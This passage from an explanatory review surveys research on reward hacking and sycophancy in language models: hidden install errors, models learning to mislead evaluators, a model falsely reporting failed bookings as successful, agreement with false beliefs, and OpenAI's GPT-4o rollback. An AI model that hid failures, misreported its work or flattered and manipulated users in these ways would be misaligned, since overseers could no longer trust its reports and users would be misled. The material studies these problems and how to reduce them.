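Partial credit for honest failure lowers the second threshold. Raising $h$ from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers it from 0.8 to 0.5, and at $h = 0.625$ it meets the first threshold, leaving no range in which the model attempts the task and lies about the result. Attempting the task raises an honest model's average reward by $p(1-h)$, and when $h$ is above 0.625, this gain is smaller than the length penalty. The model then earns the most by skipping the task and saying so, unless the grader can tell a failed attempt from no attempt and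 gives credit only for the attempt.

These results assume that the model knows when it has failed, that the grader never rejects completed work, and that a false claim is equally likely to be caught whether or not the model tried. The last assumption is doubtful, because a false claim is probably harder to catch in a half-converted codebase than in an untouched one, which would favour working and lying. The results also assume that a caught lie scores 0. If it scored −1, both thresholds would halve, to 0.1875 and 0.4.

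The sharp switches come from assuming that training reaches the best policy. With a KL penalty, the change is gradual. Suppose the grader catches half of all false claims, so that after a failure, lying earns an average reward of 0.5 and an honest report earns 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the reweighting formula multiplies the odds of lying by $e^3$, or about 20. If the grader catches 75%, lying's advantage shrinks from 0.3 to 0.05, and the odds rise by only about 65%. A model that almost never lied at the start would still rarely lie after that increase.

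*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) also predicts abrupt switches between safe and unsafe behaviour, but for a different reason. It treats the model as an agent with mistaken beliefs about its environment, such as one that confuses agreement with correctness. In this theory, those beliefs determine which behaviours can persist, and a larger reward for good behaviour may not help. In the illustration above, the model has no mistaken beliefs, and a better grader is enough to change its behaviour.

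### Evaluators who see only part of the work

A single probability of catching a false claim doesn't describe how an evaluator reaches a judgment. People often have to guess what happened from what a model shows them. For example, when ChatGPT browses the web, users rate the answer without seeing the pages it read. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what training on such feedback rewards in *When Your AIs Deceive You*.

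In their model, an evaluator compares two runs of a task but sees only partial observations of each, such as a log file. It uses these to form a belief about what the system did, and tends to prefer the run with the higher expected value under that belief. Standard training treats these preferences as if they came from someone who saw everything. Given unlimited comparisons, it therefore finds the policy that looks best to the evaluator, which may not be the best policy.

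Write $J$ for a policy's average true value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ for the average value the evaluator would assign to it. For any single run, the evaluator may overestimate the value or underestimate it. Let $E^+$ be the average overestimate and $E^-$ the average underestimate, each counted as zero on runs where the error goes the other way. Then for every policy

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-$$

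Lang and colleagues use these quantities to define two failures, both relative to a reference policy. Deceptive inflation means that a policy raises both the overestimate and its apparent value. Overjustification means that it reduces the underestimate but lowers the true value. They compare an overjustifying model to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

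The main theorem is that if training on partial observations goes wrong, at least one of these failures must occur. This follows from the identity above. Suppose the trained policy has the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not the highest $J$, and the truly best policy doesn't have the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$. The trained policy then has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best one, so its gap $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger. Since this gap equals $E^+ - E^-$, the trained policy must have a larger overestimate $E^+$, which is deceptive inflation, or a smaller underestimate $E^-$, which is overjustification. Neither failure requires intent, which is also true of reward hacking in general.

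In the simplest example, an assistant has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics processors. The evaluator sees only the log. The assistant can install CUDA normally, in which case a failure prints an error. It can also add a short command that discards error messages, or skip CUDA. A successful installation looks the same in the log with or without the command. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant skipped the step or hid a failure.

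Suppose, for illustration, that skipping CUDA is worth 0, a visible failure −1 and a hidden failure −2, because a hidden failure is harder to repair. If the evaluator thinks a silent log conceals a failure with probability $q$, it values silence at $-2q$, so hiding errors beats showing them whenever $q$ is below one half. The assistant then loses nothing on successful runs, and on failed runs it replaces a visible error with a silent log that the evaluator rates higher. This is deceptive inflation, and it can be rewarded even though the evaluator knows that errors may be hidden and partly allows for it.

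More suspicion doesn't always help. In a second example, the assistant installs NumPy, a Python library. With normal logging, a successful installation prints nothing. Detailed logging proves success but produces pages of output that the evaluator would rather not read. The evaluator wants the assistant to install NumPy with normal logging, but neither trusting nor distrusting silence teaches it to do that. An evaluator who distrusts silence teaches the assistant to use detailed logging, which is overjustification. If the evaluator trusts silence, the assistant learns to skip the installation, because skipping never prints an error and installing with normal logging sometimes does.

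The second example shows that laziness can occur without a length penalty. Work that leaves no visible trace gets no reward even if it succeeds, and it may introduce an error. In Redwood Research's account, a real async conversion carried the same risk because it could have broken tests that were already passing.

Lang and colleagues checked these predictions in small simulations with an artificial evaluator. In the CUDA example, the trained behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted, and in the NumPy example it did so in all but four cases. They also gave the training method information about what the evaluator could and couldn't see. They tested this corrected method on four cases where standard training had chosen the wrong behaviour, and it chose the right one in three. In the fourth, the feedback wasn't enough to determine the true values. A successful CUDA installation looks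 the same whether or not the assistant discards errors, so comparisons can't show how much the difference would matter to the evaluator.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator doesn't know which policy produced the run. If an ideal reasoner knew the policy exactly, apparent and true value would coincide, because the reasoner could work out how often a silent log meant failure. Real labellers have partial knowledge of the policy. Those who have checked many silent logs and found failures will start to give such logs lower scores, so the incentive to hide errors should weaken as evaluators gain experience with a particular model. It could return when a new model looks successful in a different way.

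### An experiment on misled evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on flawed feedback makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. They used what they described as a standard pipeline, without prompting models to deceive or training them on deceptive examples. They chose two tasks for which they could check the right answer without relying on evaluators' judgments.

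The first was reading comprehension. Each question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, and two possible answers. A 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2 chose an answer and argued for it. The researchers trained one version with a reward model built from people's judgments of such arguments, and another with a reward model built from data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, then had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right.

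The second task was programming, with a 7-billion-parameter coding model. In a pilot study, evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests the dataset had for each problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' judgments, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. Ten students with Python experience then evaluated the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could write and run their own tests.

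In all three versions, training made people approve the model's answers more often while correctness barely improved. The table gives approval as a change in percentage points. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Training | Approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
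| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than a coin toss. They tried at least as hard as before. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

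Evaluators' comments suggest how the trained models misled them. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but after training the evidence sounded relevant and the argument no longer contradicted itself. The trained coding model wrote programs with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which its wrong programs often passed. In one case, its program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

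A control run gives some evidence that the reward caused this. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and acceptance of wrong answers increased much less. The reading result is harder to interpret, because rewarding the right choice did nothing to encourage a good explanation, and evaluators often marked the model's unconvincing arguments as unsure. On programming, evaluators became better at judging how far to trust the code.

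Error rates also rose for most individual human evaluators: 71% and 76% on the two versions of the reading task, and 90% on programming. However, the programming study had only ten evaluators, and its result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

### What a partial replication changed

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) had planned to build on the experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they examined its code and concluded that bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. Using the original setup for the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward, they reproduced the training result, in which the reward rose while accuracy slipped. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

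The code cut each story to a few hundred tokens before passing it to the policy. When Chandna and colleagues checked the shortened stories with GPT-4o, it classified 86% to 88% of them as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the story. Because the policy could rarely find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, training could improve little except how persuasively the policy wrote.

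They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and asked the policy to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original setup. They tested these changes on only one of the three versions and did not repeat the human study.

It is less clear which change made the difference. In a further run, the researchers kept the new model and prompts but withheld the story again. Accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which means the new model or prompts had already removed what the researchers counted as reward hacking. This conflicts with their statement that the missing text was entirely responsible for it. Flat accuracy with a rising reward would also still fit the original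 claim that approval increased without correctness. People would have to read the new arguments to show whether the arguments had become more misleading.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, because people short of time can't check a long text either. The researchers also said that popular training software commonly truncates its inputs, and that they had never prompted, fine-tuned or explicitly rewarded the model to deceive anyone. The comparison with people short of time partly justifies the blind reward model, which is an extreme case of the evaluators in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, but it doesn't explain why the policy's input should also omit most of the story. The human judges whose ratings trained the task-specific reward model also had help that the reward model lacked, including a tool that marked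 which quotations were genuine. The published paper called the setup standard without mentioning either restriction.

The reading results are therefore weak evidence about well-run commercial training, where developers would try to give both models the relevant text. They remain evidence about what happens when a grader can't check the work. The human evaluators had the passage, but arguments shaped by a grader without access to it misled them more often than before.

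The programming result is harder to dismiss because its reward came from running the code, but it has a milder version of the same fault. The training setup cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model without these limits, so it is still unknown how much of the 18-point rise in accepted wrong programs they explain.

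## Does training on human approval make models sycophantic?

The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study approved wrong answers because they could not reliably check them in the time they had. A model can also win approval more simply, by agreeing with people, who may like an answer that supports what they already think. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic carried out the first full study of this possibility in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, then looked for a cause in the human preference judgments used in such training.

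All five assistants praised an argument, poem or mathematical solution more when the user claimed to like it, and less when the user claimed to dislike it. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants sometimes switched to a wrong one, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27% (for Llama 2). The assistants also often went along with users who credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, although they could name the right one when asked. All five had been trained on internet text and with supervised fine-tuning as well as human feedback, so these tests alone don't establish the cause.

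### Do graders prefer agreement?

Sharma and colleagues studied what labellers reward using 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers choose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature changed the odds that a crowdworker would choose an answer, with the others held fixed. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

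No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. Truthfulness also raised the chance of winning. The two qualities conflict only when the user is wrong, so the researchers also tested that case directly.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used 266 misconceptions to compare answers that argued for each one with answers that corrected it. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the preference for agreement, because the bare corrections gave no reasons and each sycophantic answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts under another Anthropic reward model. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the sycophantic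 answers, although on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. On hard questions, some of the apparent preference for agreement may therefore be a failure to recognise the truth.

Preferring agreement is also reasonable when the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separated warranted agreement from unwarranted agreement. A language model graded each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and labeled the user's claim as valid, invalid, contested or something else. On 299 test items, the model's labels for whether agreement was inappropriate matched the human majority 92% of the time.

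The researchers graded 41,783 examples from three datasets. Besides HH-RLHF, they used Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, and Community Alignment, which gathers choices from annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

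| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Overall gap | Gap on valid factual claims | Gap on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall gaps are small, and much of the preference for agreement appears where agreeing was correct. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters favoured the more agreeable answer most strongly when the user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. On the same kind of claim, Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. The stakes of a claim had no consistent effect. From low to high stakes, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena and fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

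These figures do not control for other qualities, as the regression on HH-RLHF did, so a more agreeable answer may also have been clearer or more useful. But they count against the idea that people simply choose whichever answer agrees with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe a less obvious danger, which arises if users are usually right. Answers that agree with them can then be preferred for good reasons, but a reward model trained on those preferences can still learn to score agreement highly in general. It would be accurate on most prompts but wrong when the user needs correcting.

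### From labellers' choices to a reward gap

Shapira and colleagues, whose covariance formula gives the effect of a reward on any feature of the answers, also worked out when labellers' choices produce a reward that favours agreement. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Some of the starting model's answers agree with it and others correct it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in score between two answers equals the log odds that labellers choose the first. Averaging over all pairs of an agreeing answer $a$ and a correcting answer $c$ gives

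$$B = E\left[\log \frac{P(a \text{ beats } c)}{P(c \text{ beats } a)}\right]$$

If comparisons are unlimited and labellers' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, $B$ is the average reward gap between agreement and correction. When $B$ is positive, light optimisation increases agreement with the false belief. Real choices won't fit exactly, so Shapira and colleagues also prove a version of the result that allows for error. Suppose the reward model's predictions for these pairs are off by $\varepsilon$ on average, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. The reward gap is then at least $B - \varepsilon/[\delta(1-\delta)]$. With an average error of two percentage points and probabilities between 20% and 80%, the amount subtracted is 0.125. A steady 56% preference for agreement gives a $B$ of about 0.24, so the reward gap would still be positive.

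Labellers can prefer agreement in most comparisons and still produce a negative $B$. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers beat any correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is crude and loses 99% of the time. $B$ is then about −0.09, and very light optimisation makes agreement slightly rarer. Stronger optimisation drops the crude answer and favours the other nine. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of agreeing rise to about 52 times their starting value.

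To see how common such gaps are, the researchers took factual questions and added either a user's wrong suggestion or an "Are you sure?" challenge. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest. This result is close to a consistency check, because the researchers used the same kind of score to sort the prompts and to select the answers, although they sorted the prompts using answers from a different model. In a separate comparison, a model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than its supervised predecessor.

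Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that bias is strongest when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to choose the answer that shares it. The Meta figures only partly support this. Voters in Chatbot Arena judge answers to their own prompts and favour agreement most on invalid moral claims, but the overall gap is larger in HH-RLHF. Users who click thumbs-up buttons in a product also judge answers to their own prompts, and OpenAI used this kind of feedback in its GPT-4o update of April 2025.

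### Why a small average preference can still matter

Optimisation can turn a slight preference into a large one, as in the earlier example of the assured answer. Sharma and colleagues found preferences of up to 56% for a single feature. With $\beta = 0.1$, a 56% preference for agreement would raise the rate at which a model agrees with a false belief from 20% to nearly three-quarters at the optimum.

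An average can also hide larger preferences that point in opposite directions. Suppose that agreement scores 0.3 higher than correction on 35% of prompts and 0.3 lower on the other 65%, so the grader favours correction on average. Suppose also that the starting model agrees with the user's error 10% of the time on every prompt. With very light optimisation ($\beta = 1$), agreement falls to about 9.5%. With stronger optimisation ($\beta = 0.1$), it rises to 69% on the first group of prompts and falls below 1% on the second, for an overall rate of about 25%. The overall rate rises because agreement can fall by at most ten points where the reward favours correction, but can rise by up to ninety where the reward favours agreement.

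The calculation assumes that a policy can behave differently on each kind of prompt. A real model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so what it learns on one group also changes its behavior on the other. Developers also stop training well before the optimum. Experiments show how much of the predicted change occurs in practice.

### What training did in experiments

Sharma and colleagues found mixed evidence of sycophancy from training in Anthropic's Claude 2. When they used Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers, the assistant became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or wrong attribution of a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model repeated wrong attributions more often and tailored its feedback more to the user's tastes. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began and remained afterwards.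 The researchers argue that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy would have removed it.

They also measured how often the reward model missed truthful answers. They prompted a model to be sycophantic and generated 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions. A perfect grader could find a truthful answer for about 75% of the misconceptions, but Claude 2's reward model picked one for only about 25%. Its choices improved when a request for truthful answers was added to its input. Selecting answers with a reward model can therefore reduce sycophancy from a poor starting point but still leave far more of it than a better grader would.

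The wording of an automated judge's instructions can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They chose them from a list of 3,602, based on values observed in real conversations between people and AI models. Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, then wrote a grading rubric for each value from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A second rubric for each value rewarded the opposite of that value.

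The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, separately on each of the 40 rubrics. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to the same prompt against one another. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show a value agreed inappropriately on 39.88% of test prompts, compared with 36.93% for those trained on the opposites and 37.89% for a model trained with a neutral judge. The difference between the paired rubrics grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 at the end, and was still growing when training stopped. Supportiveness produced the largest difference, at 5.98 points.

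This supports the claim that training amplifies a grader's preference, because only the rubric differed between the runs in each pair. The effect was modest even with rubrics that openly rewarded agreement. When the researchers drew 20 values at random instead, the differences went in both directions, so a rubric for a pleasant trait does not always encourage flattery.

Training on users' ratings produced much larger changes in a simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already gone through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, training made replies with a thumbs-up more likely and those with a thumbs-down less likely. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging simulated users who wanted to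 take drugs, steal or commit violence, and strongly endorsing even extreme political views.

In another scenario, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to question whether the trip was a good idea, or to carry on as if nothing had happened. So the same pressure from ratings led to both sycophancy and overselling.

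The researchers then made the feedback more realistic in a scenario where users treated the model as a therapist. Only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the rest rated good advice higher. The model learned to recognise the 2% from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them, even when the descriptions did not call them gullible. Training can therefore exploit a far smaller share than the 35% in the earlier illustration, provided the model can identify which users or prompts lead to rewards for agreement.

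Harm confined to a few users is hard to detect. Standard sycophancy tests often showed little change even when all users gave exploitable ratings, and they showed none when only 2% of users did. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved scores on these tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, it stopped the model from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

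Williams and colleagues used simulated users and decided what those users would reward, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about real products. They also acknowledge that some of the scenarios are unrealistic. Their experiment does show that this kind of feedback, where it exists, can quickly overcome earlier safety training.

### Does sycophancy start before any reward?

Developers of a few open models release a copy after each stage of training, so researchers can see when sycophancy appears. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One test measured how often a model gave up a correct answer after a rebuttal. Another measured how often it agreed with the user's stated opinion, where 50% would be neutral. The third measured how often, when giving advice, it validated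 users, avoided direct guidance or accepted their framing. The table gives the sycophancy score after each stage, in per cent.

| Test | Model | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
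| Shares the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Validates the user in advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Over all nine, the average change was only 0.3 points. Between pretraining and the end of supervised fine-tuning, before any grader had scored the models' answers, opinion-sharing rose by 8 to 20 points and validation in advice by 27 to 35. In SmolLM3, most of the rise in opinion-sharing came during mid-training, which continues pretraining on a smaller, higher-quality mix of data, rather than during supervised fine-tuning. These early increases are the strongest evidence against the claim that rewards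 created the sycophancy in these models. The advice results call for some caution because sympathy towards someone with a problem can be appropriate, and part of the rise may reflect a model learning to answer like an assistant.

Even when sycophancy does not rise, the preference data may also not be neutral. SmolLM3 already shared the user's opinion 92% of the time before preference training, which left little room for an increase. Yang and colleagues identified a pattern of activity inside the models that made answers more agreeable when strengthened, though only weakly in OLMo 3. In all three families, the chosen answers in the preference data activated this pattern more than the rejected ones did. However, supervised training contained 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training, and the four datasets that activated the pattern most strongly in each family all came from supervised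 training.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that, on their measure, OLMo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during preference training and stayed high afterwards. Yang and colleagues also found an increase at that stage on all three tests, but of no more than 4 points. The size of the increase evidently depends on the test.

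Blank and colleagues also trained 15 models on pairs of answers in which one teacher model wrote the chosen answer and another wrote the rejected one. The ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates strongly predicted how sycophantic the trained model became. Preference training can therefore pass on a teacher's sycophancy even when no grader favours agreement in the pairs. A GPT model judged the comparisons behind much of the preference data for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, so neither study tests the effect of human approval alone.

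In the study by Yang and colleagues, frontier models that had gone through preference training wrote a sizeable share of the supervised examples. An open model trained on those examples could thus learn by imitation a habit that a reward had strengthened in the frontier models. As a first check, the researchers measured a collection of human preferences from Stanford and found that it activated the agreeable pattern less than either kind of training data did. That weakens the suspicion, but one dataset isn't enough to establish how developers trained the frontier models. A clearer test would compare supervised training on examples from models with and without preference training.

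Sycophancy may also come from pretraining, though the evidence long seemed contradictory. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large pretrained models already tended to agree with users' stated opinions, and that reinforcement learning neither increased nor removed this tendency. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, recount that a later rerun of one of the tests on OpenAI's pretrained models found little or no sycophancy. The pretrained models in the table agreed with the user about 72% of the time. Online discussions often take place among people who agree, so a model could learn to agree by predicting text, without any reward. Recent models may also have been trained on text by earlier assistants.

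Yao and colleagues argue that researchers had been measuring two different behaviours as sycophancy. They tested 13 model versions from five families on multiple-choice questions. In one set-up, the prompt contained a claim, such as "I think the answer is B". In the other, the user objected after the model had answered.

They also separated how strongly a claim influences a model from how firm the model's answer is. Suppose a model gives its own answer a 90% probability and the answer suggested by the claim 5%. Its own answer leads by log(90/5), or about 2.9. A claim that reduces the lead by 2 leaves the answer unchanged. The same claim would overturn an answer that leads 60% to 30%, because that lead is about 0.7. Post-training made every family's answers firmer, so a trained model could change its answer less often while responding just as strongly to the claim.

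Pretrained models already deferred to claims in the prompt. They moved further towards a professor's answer than an unreliable stranger's, and the ranking of sources mostly stayed the same after post-training. In ten comparisons between kinds of claim, repeated across models and datasets, the direction matched in 196 of 200 cases. Some of this deference is reasonable, since a professor's opinion is evidence. But some of it isn't a response to an opinion, since a sentence that only mentioned option B had at least half the effect of a professor endorsing it.

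The results were different when users objected to an answer in conversation. When the objection gave no reason, pretrained models abandoned at most 20% of their correct answers, except for one model's less certain answers. Released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they were least certain of, and between 6% and 52% of those they were most certain of. The behaviour was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3, but in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

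This result conflicts with the first rows of the table, where pretrained models gave up most of their correct answers. Differences between the tests could explain the conflict. Yang and colleagues used up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals and had a language model judge free-form replies, while Yao and colleagues used a single bare objection and measured the probability of each answer letter directly. Pretrained models often ramble in conversation, so their scores are especially sensitive to such choices.

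The evidence from both teams is consistent with rewards playing a limited role. A model can begin learning to agree with a view in the prompt during pretraining, and it can begin learning to back down through imitation. Preference training then strengthens or weakens these behaviours depending on the data, as the covariance formula would predict.

### Warmth and user profiles

A developer may also train for warmth because users value it and get sycophancy as a side effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. This is an alternative to blaming approval ratings, but warmth can also be an imperfect measure of what helps people. If a grader rewards warmth because warm answers usually help, and the model produces warmth by leaving out corrections, that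 is reward hacking. Reward has no direct part in it if the model becomes sycophantic by imitating warm examples.

Sycophancy can also increase after training. Many assistants add a description of the user, or earlier conversations, to the text the model reads before it answers. The Meta researchers tested 14 models from five developers on prompts designed to invite agreement with weak claims. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. A profile of someone else had little effect. A long, unrelated conversation about science and mathematics lowered the rate by 1.45 points, so extra text alone did not cause the increase.

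The increase shrank when 32,000 tokens of conversation separated the profile from the question. The profile added 3.87 points after a science conversation and 1.82 after a conversation with the same user. Personal conversations without a profile raised the rate by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when they came from a different user.

A model's parameters are the same with and without a profile, so differences in reward can't explain why it agrees more when given one. Users who have memory switched on may therefore meet more sycophancy than tests without memory suggest. But the effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Every model received the same profiles, so that variation must come from how developers built and trained the models. The users and their questions were synthetic, so the average is not an estimate of how much real profiles matter.

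### A penalty on agreement

If the reward does amplify agreement, the developer could subtract something from the score of agreeing answers. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that would stop optimisation from making a model more sycophantic than it was at the start. Let $M_a$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's agreeing answers to a prompt with a false belief, and $M_c$ the average over its corrections. By the reweighting formula, optimisation multiplies the odds of agreement by $M_a/M_c$. A penalty $\kappa$ on every agreeing answer multiplies them by a further $e^{-\kappa/\beta}$. The two effects cancel when

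$$\kappa = \beta \log \frac{M_a}{M_c}$$

If the result is negative, optimisation was already reducing agreement and no penalty is needed. In the example with nine persuasive agreeing answers and one crude one, $\kappa$ is about 0.4 at $\beta = 0.1$. The average reward gap in that example was slightly negative, so a developer who relied on it would have set no penalty.

Of all the policies that keep agreement from rising, this correction produces the one closest, in KL divergence, to what ordinary training would produce. It lowers the probability of all agreeing answers to a prompt by the same factor, so the reward still determines which agreeing answers and which corrective answers are most likely. Because a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, the researchers also derive a single average penalty for all prompts with false beliefs.

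They did not train a model with either version, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-n sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. To apply the penalty, a developer would have to identify which users hold false beliefs and automatically detect agreement, even when a model only hints at it. Optimisation could then favour answers that agree in ways the detector misses, much as the booking model found a subtler tactic once a filter had blocked its lies. The penalty also uses the starting model as its baseline, so for the three open models that Yang and colleagues tested, it would have preserved any sycophancy learned in earlier stages.

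## What did the GPT-4o episode of April 2025 show?

Most experiments on sycophancy use small models or simulated users. In April 2025, OpenAI came close to running one on the public when it added users' ratings to the reward for GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two posts explaining what had gone wrong.

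OpenAI began releasing the updated model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday the company could see the problem, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation, to limit the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

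OpenAI's second post, on 2 May, described the checks the model had passed. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, had generally looked good. In an A/B test, where some users get the new version while the rest keep the old one, the small group with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, while others were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Staff had been discussing GPT-4o's sycophancy for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong.

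### How much the episode proves

The sequence of events fits the reward explanation. OpenAI added an approval signal to the reward, sycophancy rose, and the updated model also did well on the approval figures used to check it. The rollback strengthens the case a little because the older version was more balanced, so the cause must lie somewhere in the update rather than in a sudden change in what people were asking.

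But the update contained several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It published no ablation, a comparison in which developers remove one change at a time to see whether the behaviour goes away. It also didn't publish rates of sycophancy before and after the update, so its account doesn't show how large the increase was.

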